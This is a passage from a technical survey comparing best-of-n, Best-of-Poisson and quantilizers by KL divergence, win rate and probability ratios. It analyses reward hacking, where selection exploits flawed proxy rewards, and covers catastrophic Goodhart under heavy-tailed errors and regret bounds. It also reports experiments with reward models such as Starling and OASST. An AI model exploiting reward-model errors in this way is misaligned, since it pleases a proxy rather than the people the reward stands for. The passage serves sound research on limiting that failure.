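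Best-of-Poisson, with its random number of draws, instead aims at the tilted rank. With μ again as the mean of the Poisson number, averaging the ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the possible values of n gives

(μu + 1) · exp( μ(u − 1) ).

The exponential factor is exactly a tilt of the rank, and the factor in front changes much more slowly when μ is large. The mean rank is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ². *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that, at equal mean rank, the KL of Best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the optimal tilt by at most 0.007 nats. For best-of-n with whole-number n, the excess is largest at n = 3, where it is about 0.023 nats.

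With an average of ten draws, Best-of-Poisson has a win rate of 90.1% and uses about 0.0001 nats more than necessary. Best-of-n would use about 0.006 nats too many at that win rate. Both excesses are negligible in practice, so the main advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value, which allows finer control than a whole number of draws. Like best-of-n, it depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can fall well short of the optimum for raw reward.

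## 2025: a quantilizer and best-of-n set to the same KL

Best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL, so a quantilizer with the same KL can do only slightly better and may do worse. Beirami and colleagues analyze best-of-n alongside a quantilizer that is easy to run and whose KL is easy to calculate, which helps show how much worse a quantilizer does.

### Drawing until an outcome passes

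Rewind-and-repeat, which draws from the base distribution until an outcome reaches a fixed reward threshold, is a q-quantilizer, where q is the chance that a single draw passes. Its KL is therefore log(1/q), and it needs 1/q draws on average. The win rate takes one more step. With probability 1 − q, the opposing base draw falls below the threshold and loses. With probability q, it is in the same top fraction as the returned outcome, and each side is then equally likely to win. The win rate is

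(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

These formulas are exact even when rewards tie, because a threshold either accepts or rejects all outcomes with the same reward. On the fair coin, a threshold that only heads can reach gives q = 1/2, a KL of log 2, a win rate of 75% and an average of two flips. However, ties limit the possible values of q. No threshold on the coin gives q = 3/4, for example.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, had already derived this KL for a language model that keeps sampling until its reply meets a constraint, such as containing a certain phrase. They also note that the resulting distribution has the smallest KL from the base of any distribution that always meets the constraint. So any rule that always returns something from the top tenth has a KL of at least 2.30 nats, and a 0.1-quantilizer attains this minimum.

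Kim and colleagues prove that a model can't always be trained to produce such replies directly, without redrawing. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, there are models and constraints for which no efficient model that writes one token at a time has exactly the right distribution. They recommend training a model to pass more often, then redrawing from it until a reply passes. If the trained model passes 20% of the time, this takes five draws on average, even when the original model would need a thousand. But the output distribution is then only close to a quantilizer's, and the probability ratio can exceed 1/q, so Taylor's cost guarantee no longer applies.

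### Reading the KL from the number of draws

The KL of rewind-and-repeat can be estimated from the number of draws it took, M, without knowing q. Beirami and colleagues prove that H_{M−1} equals the KL on average, where H_k is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0.

The proof fits on one line. The sum H_{M−1} includes the term 1/i exactly when the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − q)ⁱ, so its average is

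Σ (1 − q)ⁱ / i = log(1/q),

where i runs over all positive whole numbers.

For example, the estimate is H₉, or 2.83 nats, if the tenth draw is the first to pass, and zero if the first draw passes. The variance of a single estimate is Σ (1 − q)ⁱ / i², which never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation is at most 1.28 nats for any q. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to at most 0.13 nats. A more obvious estimate, log M, is about 0.58 nats too low on average when q is small.

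Using one threshold for every prompt gives each prompt its own q. Suppose the threshold for letters is 80 points. Half of a model's thank-you notes might reach it, but only one in a thousand of its legal complaints. The KLs are then 0.69 and 6.91 nats, and the average numbers of draws are 2 and 1,000. With equal numbers of both prompts, the average KL is 3.80 nats. A shared q of 0.022 would give the same average KL, with about 45 draws for either kind of letter. The fixed threshold instead selects most strongly on the prompts where replies rarely reach it, and makes the legal complaints that do reach it a thousand times as likely. If no reply to a prompt can reach the threshold, the procedure never stops.

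### The exchange rate

Without atoms, a quantilizer and best-of-n have the same KL when log(1/q) = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives

q = exp( (n − 1)/n ) / n.

The product nq rises from 1 at n = 1 toward e, about 2.72, as n grows. At n = 10 it is 2.46, so best-of-10 has the same KL as a quantilizer with q = 0.246.

| n | KL (nats) | Matching q | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, quantilizer | Maximum ratio, best-of-n | Maximum ratio, quantilizer |
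|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.824 | 66.7% | 58.8% | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.246 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 10 | 4.07 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.042 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 64 | 23.9 |

Best-of-n has the higher win rate in every row. The gap is small at n = 64 only because both rules rarely lose there. For large n, the quantilizer loses to a base draw e/2 times as often as best-of-n does, or about 36% more often.

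The maximum ratios differ much more. At n = 10, the two ratio curves cross at rank 0.905. Best-of-10 puts 63% of its probability above that point, and the quantilizer puts 39% there. Between ranks 0.754 and 0.905, best-of-10 has 31% and the quantilizer 61%. The remaining 6% of best-of-10's probability is below rank 0.754, where the quantilizer has none. So at the same KL, best-of-n gives more probability to the very highest-scoring outcomes, but also a little to mediocre ones.

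The quantilizer needs fewer draws to reach the same KL. It takes 4.07 draws on average to match best-of-10, and for large n best-of-n needs e times as many. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n raises the reward more for a given KL, while rewind-and-repeat raises it more for a given amount of computation. They suggest that combining the two might do well on both measures.

One of the paper's examples shows how the win rates differ when there are atoms. A model has three possible replies, with base probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. A threshold that excludes only the worst reply gives q = 0.7, a KL of 0.36 nats and a win rate of 65%. If n can be fractional, best-of-n reaches the same KL at n ≈ 3.3, with a win rate of 69.4%. The next threshold up allows only the best reply and gives a KL of 2.30 nats. Rewind-and-repeat can't reach any KL between these two values,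 but Taylor's quantilizer can, because it can include part of an atom's probability.

### Matching something other than KL

KL is not the only quantity we could hold equal. The maximum ratio is a natural alternative, since it determines the worst-case cost.

For best-of-n, the maximum ratio is at most n, with or without ties. Best-of-n can return an outcome x only if at least one of the n draws is x, and the chance of that is at most n times the base probability of x. Without atoms, the maximum ratio is exactly n, so a quantilizer has the same maximum ratio when q = 1/n.

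At n = 10, this quantilizer has a win rate of 95%, against 90.9% for best-of-10, but its KL is also higher, at 2.30 nats instead of 1.40. The quantilizer wins more often because it always returns a sample from the top tenth. In about 35% of runs, none of the ten draws in best-of-10 is that good, and it returns the best of them anyway. Rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing until it gets a sample from the top tenth. This takes ten draws on average, but the number varies widely, with a 10% chance of needing more than 22 draws and a 1% chance of needing more than 44. Best-of-10 always takes exactly ten, and they can run in parallel.

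We could also give both rules the same win rate by setting q = 2/(n + 1). The next table compares best-of-10 with all three quantilizers. The last column gives both quantities because they are equal for each rule.

| Rule | Win rate | KL (nats) | Maximum ratio, and average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 10 |
| Quantilizer with equal KL, q = 0.246 | 87.7% | 1.40 | 4.07 |
| Quantilizer with equal win rate, q = 0.182 | 90.9% | 1.70 | 5.5 |
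| Quantilizer with equal maximum ratio, q = 0.1 | 95.0% | 2.30 | 10 |

At equal win rates, the quantilizer has a little over half the maximum ratio and needs a little over half the draws, but its KL is higher, by 0.30 nats here and by at most 0.31 for any n. Best-of-n is therefore preferable if the main concern is KL, and the quantilizer if it is the worst case. This agrees with the known optimality results. By Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer is the best rule under a cap on the ratio, while best-of-n is nearly the best under a cap on KL.

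The other Rényi divergences give further exchange rates. Without atoms, Mroueh's bound for best-of-n at order α is exact, and a quantilizer has the value log(1/q) at every order. Setting the two equal and solving gives

nq = ( (α(n − 1) + 1) / n )^(1/(α − 1)),

which approaches α^(1/(α − 1)) as n grows.

| Order α | Divergence of best-of-10 (nats) | Matching q | Limit of nq for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
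| 1/2 | 1.11 | 0.331 | 4 |
| 1 (KL) | 1.40 | 0.246 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.190 | 2 |
| Infinity | 2.30 | 0.100 | 1 |

Higher orders give more weight to the outcomes whose probability rises most, so matching best-of-10 requires a smaller q. No single q matches it at every order, because the quantilizer's ratio is constant over its top fraction while best-of-n's varies.

Other measures give different values of q for matching best-of-10. The total variation distance from the base is 1 − q for a quantilizer and 0.70 for best-of-10, so they match at q = 0.30. If the two distributions in the KL are swapped, no q below 1 gives a match. Best-of-10 then has a divergence of 9 − log 10, or 6.70 nats, while the quantilizer's is infinite because it never returns the lowest-ranked 1 − q of the base's outputs.

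### A reward that is wrong at the very top

So far, win rate has meant the win rate according to the reward. Now suppose the reward is a proxy for true value. An outcome's true value equals its rank by reward, except in the top 1%, where it is −10. Outcomes in the top 1% might be letters that flatter the scoring model and have no substance.

To find the average true value under a rule, multiply the true value at each rank by the rule's probability ratio there and integrate. For best-of-10 this gives

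∫ 10·u⁹ · u du − 10 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 0.81 − 0.96 ≈ −0.14,

where the integral runs from 0 to 0.99.

| Rule | KL (nats) | Chance of a flawed outcome | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1% | 0.39 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 1.40 | 4.1% | 0.43 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 9.6% | −0.14 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 10% | −0.15 |

The quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-10 does slightly better than the base, while best-of-10 does much worse than the base. The quantilizer with the same maximum ratio as best-of-10 does about as badly as best-of-10, despite its much higher KL. In this example the maximum ratio predicts the damage and KL does not, because the flaw is where best-of-n's ratio is highest.

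*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a way to see when best-of-n goes wrong. Its starting point is that the reward model affects the average true value only through v(u), the average true value at each rank u. Going from N draws to N + 1 changes the result by

∫ u^N · (1 − u) dv(u).

Here dv(u) is the change in true value as we move up the ranking, and its weight u^N · (1 − u) is greatest near rank 1 − 1/N. In our example, true value rises steadily up to rank 0.99 and then drops by 10.99. The drop has a small weight at low n, but it is large enough to matter. A second draw gains 0.17 from the rise and loses 0.11 to the drop. A third gains only 0.08 and again loses 0.11. So the average true value peaks at 0.45 when n = 2, and from n = 4 onward it is below the base distribution's average.

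Lowering a quantilizer's q, by contrast, removes the outcomes at the cutoff, which raises the average true value as long as those outcomes are worth less than the average of the ones that remain. Here the best q is about 0.47, with an average true value of 0.53. This is clearly better than best-of-n achieves at any n, but finding this q requires knowing how the reward fails.

Which rule does better depends on how common the flaw is. As Wahi notes, the chance that best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If only one outcome in a million were flawed, best-of-10 would return one about once in 100,000 replies and the KL-matched quantilizer about once in 246,000. Both risks would barely affect the average true value, and best-of-10 would have the higher average because its other outcomes are better. If flawed outcomes have a true value of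 −10, the two rules break even when about one outcome in 2,000 is flawed.

The comparison also depends on where the flaw is. If the bad 1% lies between ranks 0.80 and 0.81 instead, the quantilizer with q = 0.246 still returns it 4.1% of the time and averages 0.44. Best-of-10 returns it only 1.4% of the time and averages 0.76. The quantilizer is equally likely to return a flaw of this size anywhere in its top fraction, while best-of-n is most likely to return one at the top.

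The replies with the highest proxy reward may be flawed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares best-of-n to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, best-of-n is more likely to select a reply whose proxy reward is too high than one whose proxy reward is accurate, and more so as n grows.

The same paper states a theorem that would make a good n easier to find. It says that as n increases, the average true reward either never changes direction or changes direction exactly once. This holds for the example above but not in general. Suppose the true reward is 1 between ranks 0.3 and 0.8 and again above 0.999, and zero elsewhere. Its average under best-of-n is 0.50 at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 2 and 0.05 at n = 50, then rises to 0.99 by n = 5,000. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that the true reward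 changes direction at most once along the ranking. Without one, a drop after the first peak doesn't show that all larger values of n are worse.

### When best-of-n can stand in for a quantilizer

Some people in online discussions of quantilizers recommend best-of-n as a simpler method that is almost as good. Whether they are right depends mainly on which quantilizer they mean.

The claim is reasonable for q = 1/n. Best-of-n never makes an outcome more than n times as likely, so it satisfies Taylor's requirement with the same factor as the 1/n-quantilizer. For example, best-of-10 can raise the expected value of any cost function at most tenfold. Its win rate is about four percentage points lower than the 0.1-quantilizer's, but it doesn't require finding a threshold.

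The sort-and-pick procedure makes the connection closer. When it picks at random from the best k of N draws, Sriraman and Block show that its win rate is

1 − (k + 1) / (2(N + 1)).

With k = 1 this is best-of-N, so best-of-10 is a 0.1-quantilizer estimated from only ten draws. Keeping the top tenth of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws gives win rates of 90.9%, 94.6% and 94.95%, approaching the 95% of an exact 0.1-quantilizer. The maximum ratio never exceeds N/k, which is 10 in all three cases.

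With pass-or-fail rewards, best-of-n is exactly a quantilizer. Suppose a base draw passes with probability p. Best-of-n returns a passing outcome unless all n draws fail, and it doesn't change the relative probabilities within either group. A quantilizer that scales ties evenly does the same when

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

For the model that answers a math question correctly 30% of the time, best-of-10 is a quantilizer with q = 0.309. It returns a correct answer 97% of the time, and its maximum ratio is 3.24 instead of 10.

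The substitution fails when someone raises n because extra draws take little compute. Sriraman and Block construct a case with three kinds of outcome, in which a rare kind has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward. For example, 90% of a model's replies might be ordinary, 9.9% excellent, and 0.1% worthless but with the highest proxy reward. A 0.1-quantilizer returns an excellent reply 99% of the time and a worthless one 1% of the time. Best-of-10 also returns a worthless reply about 1% of the time, but an excellent one only 64% of the time. With 1,000 draws, picking at random from the top 100 still returns a worthless reply at most 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

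## 2024 to 2026: what equal KL guarantees when the reward is wrong

A KL budget by itself promises little about rare disasters. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a billion, and a policy takes it 5% of the time and otherwise follows the base distribution. The KL is

0.05 · log(0.05/10⁻⁹) + 0.95 · log 0.95 ≈ 0.886 − 0.049 ≈ 0.84 nats,

which is between the values for best-of-5 and best-of-6. Yet the action is now 50 million times as likely. A quantilizer or best-of-n with the same KL can't do anything like this, as the next table shows. The last column assumes that the action costs a million points.

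| Rule | KL (nats) | Largest possible chance of the action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.43 | 0.84 | 1 in 430 million | 0.0023 |
| Best-of-n, n ≈ 5.2 | 0.84 | 1 in 190 million | 0.0052 |
| The mixed policy | 0.84 | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |

For a KL of K nats, the maximum ratio is e^K for a quantilizer and less than e^(K+1) for best-of-n, so the two are always within a factor of e of each other. An arbitrary policy has no such cap. All that its KL guarantees about an event with base probability p is that the new probability is at most

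(K + log 2) / log(1/p).

This limit falls very slowly as p gets smaller. If the action's base probability were one in a billion billion, a policy with a KL of 0.84 nats could still take it 2.3% of the time.

To take the original action 5% of the time, a quantilizer would need a q of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, which means a KL of at least 17.7 nats. Best-of-n would need about 51 million draws and a KL of 16.8 nats, even if the action had the highest reward. For these two rules, a small KL therefore rules out a large increase in the probability of a rare harm. This limit follows from the shape of their ratio curves and may not hold for a policy trained to the same KL budget by other means.

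### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Errors in the reward can make policies like the mixed one attractive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Its results depend on how quickly P(X > t) falls as t grows. X is heavy-tailed if e^(st) · P(X > t) goes to infinity with t for every positive s, meaning that large errors are more common than under any exponential distribution. Normal and exponential errors are light-tailed.

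If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL. The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL is then roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), this is close to c for large t, so each extra point of reward requires about one nat of KL. With a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than t, at least along some sequence of thresholds, so the KL can be made as small as we like.

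If P(U > t) = 1/t² and c = 100, the average proxy reward rises by about 200 points. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats at t = 1,000 but 0.0017 nats at t = 1 million, where the policy produces an extreme score once in 10,000 outputs. A quantilizer with a KL of 0.0017 nats has q = 0.998 and can raise the average of any nonnegative score by at most 0.2%.

The true value gains almost nothing from such a policy if it is light-tailed. For any distribution with a KL of K, the gain in average V is at most

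( K + log E_B[ exp( s·(V − E_B[V]) ) ] ) / s

for every positive s. When V is light-tailed, the expectation is finite for small s, and choosing s well makes the bound go to zero along with K. When V is heavy-tailed, the expectation is infinite and the bound says nothing. So a light-tailed true value with a heavy-tailed error allows an enormous proxy reward with no real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

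The result carries over to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. It proves that these policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely let both the reward and the KL grow, which could still raise the true value.

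### When the error is light-tailed and independent

If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty reaches an arbitrarily high average true value as the penalty gets weaker.

Exponential tilting shows why. The optimal policy tilts the base by U with a constant s, which is one over the penalty weight, and

exp(s·U) = exp(s·V) · exp(s·X).

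When V and X are independent, the first factor tilts the true value exactly as it would without the error, and the second uses up KL on the error. If both are normal with standard deviation σ, a KL of K raises the average true value by √K · σ, compared with √(2K) · σ without the error. The error reduces the gain from a given KL, but a larger KL never lowers the average true value.

Kwa and colleagues also studied a rule that keeps only outcomes whose proxy reward is above a threshold. This is a quantilizer, though they do not use the name. If the independent error is heavy-tailed in a somewhat stronger sense, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to the base's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

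Suppose letters are equally likely to be good (V = 1) or bad (V = −1), and P(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. For thresholds t ≥ 2, the average true value above the threshold is 2t/(t² + 1).

| Threshold t | q | KL (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.86 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 4.57 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.02 |

Nearly every letter that passes a high threshold does so because of a huge error, and good and bad letters are about equally likely to have one. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, the letters chosen by a quantilizer with q = 0.011 would have an average true value of 0.997.

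These limits also apply to best-of-n, because best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random cutoff. Given the second-highest score among the n draws, the winner is a random base draw from above that score. The fraction of the base distribution above that score averages 2/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. With heavy-tailed independent errors, both rules eventually lose their gains, but neither falls below the base in the limit. At high selection, they can do worse than the base only if the errors depend on the true value, as in the earlier example where the top 1% was bad.

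One remedy in the paper is a bounded or light-tailed reward function. Mapping the scores into a fixed range limits what a KL-penalized policy can gain from an extreme output, but it has no effect on a quantilizer or best-of-n if it preserves the order of the scores.

### The tails of real reward models

Whether heavy tails are a practical concern depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both close to normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a less realistic base distribution than the Llama texts.

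Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that output it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. A quantilizer with q of about one in 630,000 can reach the same KL, and they note that this kind of selection would gain far more.

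This is good evidence that those two models did not give enormous rewards at low KL divergence. It is weaker evidence about their errors, because the tests measured the whole proxy reward rather than the error alone. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the favorable theorem needs independence, which probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so well.

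### Regret in expected true reward

A second line of work studies how much true reward a selection rule can lose when the reward model is accurate on average under the base. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward error by ε, the root mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over draws from the base. They measure performance by regret, the expected true reward of a better comparator policy minus that of the selection rule.

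Their measure of distance is the coverage coefficient C, the average probability ratio under the new distribution. It equals one plus the usual χ² divergence, and its log is the Rényi divergence of order two. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows why it appears. Under any rule, the average absolute difference between proxy and true reward is at most

√C · ε.

Without atoms, C is 1/q for a quantilizer and n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n. At equal KL, the bound is larger for best-of-n, but by at most 17%. At 0.84 nats, √C is 1.5 for the quantilizer, 1.7 for best-of-n, and about 1,580 for the policy that takes the one-in-a-billion action 5% of the time.

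No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss altogether. If the comparator's coverage coefficient is at most C*, then for every algorithm there is a case where the regret is at least ¼ · √C* · ε. This is because the algorithm has no access to the true reward, so drawing more samples doesn't help.

Best-of-n does not always reach that limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most about

C* · log(1/ε) / n + √n · ε,

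ignoring constants, once n is large enough. The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include something as good as the comparator's output. The second rises because selection finds more of the reward model's errors. The best n balances the two and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to a log factor, while the best possible algorithm achieves order ε. With ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than ε^(2/3) in general.

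They also prove a lower bound that grows with n. For each large enough n, some case with a small coverage coefficient has a regret of order √n · ε, up to log factors. A simple example gives the same growth. Suppose one reply in n is flawed, with a true reward √n · ε below that of the other replies, but the proxy ranks the flawed replies just above the rest. The mean squared error is (1/n) · (√n · ε)² = ε², as required. For large n, best-of-n returns a flawed reply about 63% of the time, so it loses about 0.63 · √n · ε on average. A quantilizer with the same KL has q ≈ e/n, so it returns a flawed reply 37% of the time and loses 0.37 · √n · ε.

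The flawed group is different for each n, so the bound doesn't imply that regret grows forever on a fixed problem. If the group is fixed, regret levels off once best-of-n picks from it nearly every time.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, restate this lower bound and contrast it with the win rate according to the proxy, n/(n + 1), which approaches 100% as n grows even though the true regret may be growing too. They add random noise to the scores before choosing the highest, mainly to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With Gumbel noise, this is the same as soft best-of-n. For normal errors with standard deviation σ_r and noise of scale σ, the average overestimate levels off at σ_r²/σ as n grows, while for plain best-of-n it grows without limit. Aminian and colleagues also found that this kind of smoothing helps most when the proxy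 is poor.

### How the verdict depends on the criterion

If we instead measure the comparator by its maximum ratio, C_∞, best-of-n achieves the best possible dependence on ε, up to a log factor. About C_∞ · log(1/ε) draws give a regret of order √C_∞ · ε, up to that factor. C and C_∞ are equal when the comparator is a quantilizer, because its ratio is constant wherever it is positive. They are also equal for the ideal policy for pass-or-fail rewards, which samples from the correct answers, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal for such rewards.

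For other rewards, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Like a quantilizer, it gives zero probability to everything below a cutoff, but above the cutoff the probability ratio rises linearly with the proxy reward. This rule maximizes proxy reward minus a χ² penalty. It achieves the optimal order √C* · ε, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee. They cite an earlier proof that exponential tilting can miss this guarantee for every choice of its constant, so the best rule for a KL budget is not always a good one when the reward has errors.

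Sriraman and Block count regret in win rate instead. Their measure of reward error, ε_pw, is the average disagreement between proxy and true reward about which of two base draws is better. They measure the comparator's distance by

E_M = E_B[ max(0, P(x)/B(x) − M) ],

the average amount by which its ratio exceeds M. They prove that every algorithm has a case where the win-rate regret is at least of order M · ε_pw + E_M, even with the best M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this up to a log factor.

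| Criterion | Measure of reward error | Comparator's distance from the base | Best-of-n with the best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | Mean squared error | χ² | Suboptimal in general |
| Expected true reward | Mean squared error | Maximum ratio | Optimal up to a log factor |
| Win rate | Pairwise disagreement | E_M | Optimal up to a log factor |

None of these bounds uses KL, but a KL value can be converted into a weak bound on E_M. Sriraman and Block cite a general inequality under which a comparator with KL divergence K has E_M of at most about K/(log M − 1) for large M. For K = 0.84, guaranteeing that E_M is at most 0.01 would take M of about 10³⁷, and best-of-n would need at least that many draws.

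Win rate also does not measure how harmful an action is. The policy that takes the one-in-a-billion action 5% of the time loses at most about five percentage points of win rate, whether the action is slightly rude or fatal. An optimality result for win rate is useful when the main concern is which of two replies people prefer, but it does not protect against rare catastrophes.

### The quantilizer as the remedy

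Under the win-rate criterion, best-of-n can still exploit reward errors when n is large. Sriraman and Block therefore subtract a multiple of E_M from the proxy reward and find the policy that maximizes the result. If there are no ties at the cutoff, this policy samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its regret is at most of order M · ε_pw + E_M, plus 1/N when it estimates the cutoff from N draws, so more draws only improve the guarantee.

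The pairwise error also gives a direct comparison between the two rules. Suppose a rule's maximum ratio is M. Then its true win rate is at most M · ε_pw/2 below its proxy win rate. (The factor of one half comes from counting each pair of draws in both orders.) Without atoms, the guaranteed true win rates are

best-of-n: n/(n + 1) − n · ε_pw/2

quantilizer: 1 − q/2 − ε_pw/(2q).

With an error of 1%, the best quantilizer has q = 0.1 and a guarantee of 90%, while the best choice for best-of-n is n = 13, with a guarantee of 86.4%. At an equal KL of 1.40 nats, best-of-10 has a guarantee of 85.9% and the quantilizer with q = 0.246 has one of 85.7%. Best-of-10 does better when the error is smaller, and the quantilizer does better when it is larger. These are worst-case figures, and an actual reward model's errors may be concentrated where they do less harm.

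### Experiments with quantilizers and best-of-n

Few experiments have tested quantilizers. In the 2019 tests, Carey compared q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, for which the exact KLs would be 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. As q fell, the proxy reward rose in the car and hopping-robot tasks but showed no clear trend in pinball. The true reward did not reliably rise with the proxy reward.

Scarce data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 recordings for the robot, 901 for the car and 380 for pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38, nine and four respectively. With so little data, the trained network's actual KL may differ from log(1/q).

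Best-of-n is much easier to test at scale. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (the 2025 paper on Best-of-Poisson) used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxy reward models had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

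In some runs the true reward rose with n and then fell. In others the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. With v(u) for the average true reward at rank u, the turning point for best-of-n satisfies

∫ v(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Solving this takes a sample of true rewards for calibration, but no access to the model's probabilities.

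The same paper also tested an artificially flawed proxy on 60,000 replies to a single prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except among its top-scoring replies, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of replies, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen constant scored about 10% higher than plain best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward.

Huang and colleagues tested values of n up to 8,192, where the KL is about 8 nats, on questions with right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they used the language model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unmodified model.

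| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The KL of best-of-n was almost the same in every row, but the result ranged from a clear loss to a large gain. The new algorithm helped most with the weakest reward model. Many differences between the two methods were within the margin of error, which fits the theory's prediction that best-of-n does well on pass-or-fail tasks.

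Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-n but changed the score it maximizes. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. A large prediction error suggests that a reply is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward. They tested n from 1 to 512 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

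| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a question about laundry near the top of 1,000 replies, but with the penalty the answer dropped to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. That answer also followed the required format, so some of the improvement may come from a preference for familiar formatting.

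All three scores use the same rule, so without ties or repeated replies, each has a KL of 5.24 nats and a maximum ratio of 512 at n = 512. But accuracy at that KL on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was 1.7%, 11.0% or 22.1%, depending on the score. The penalty network had been trained only on GSM8K problems, a different task.
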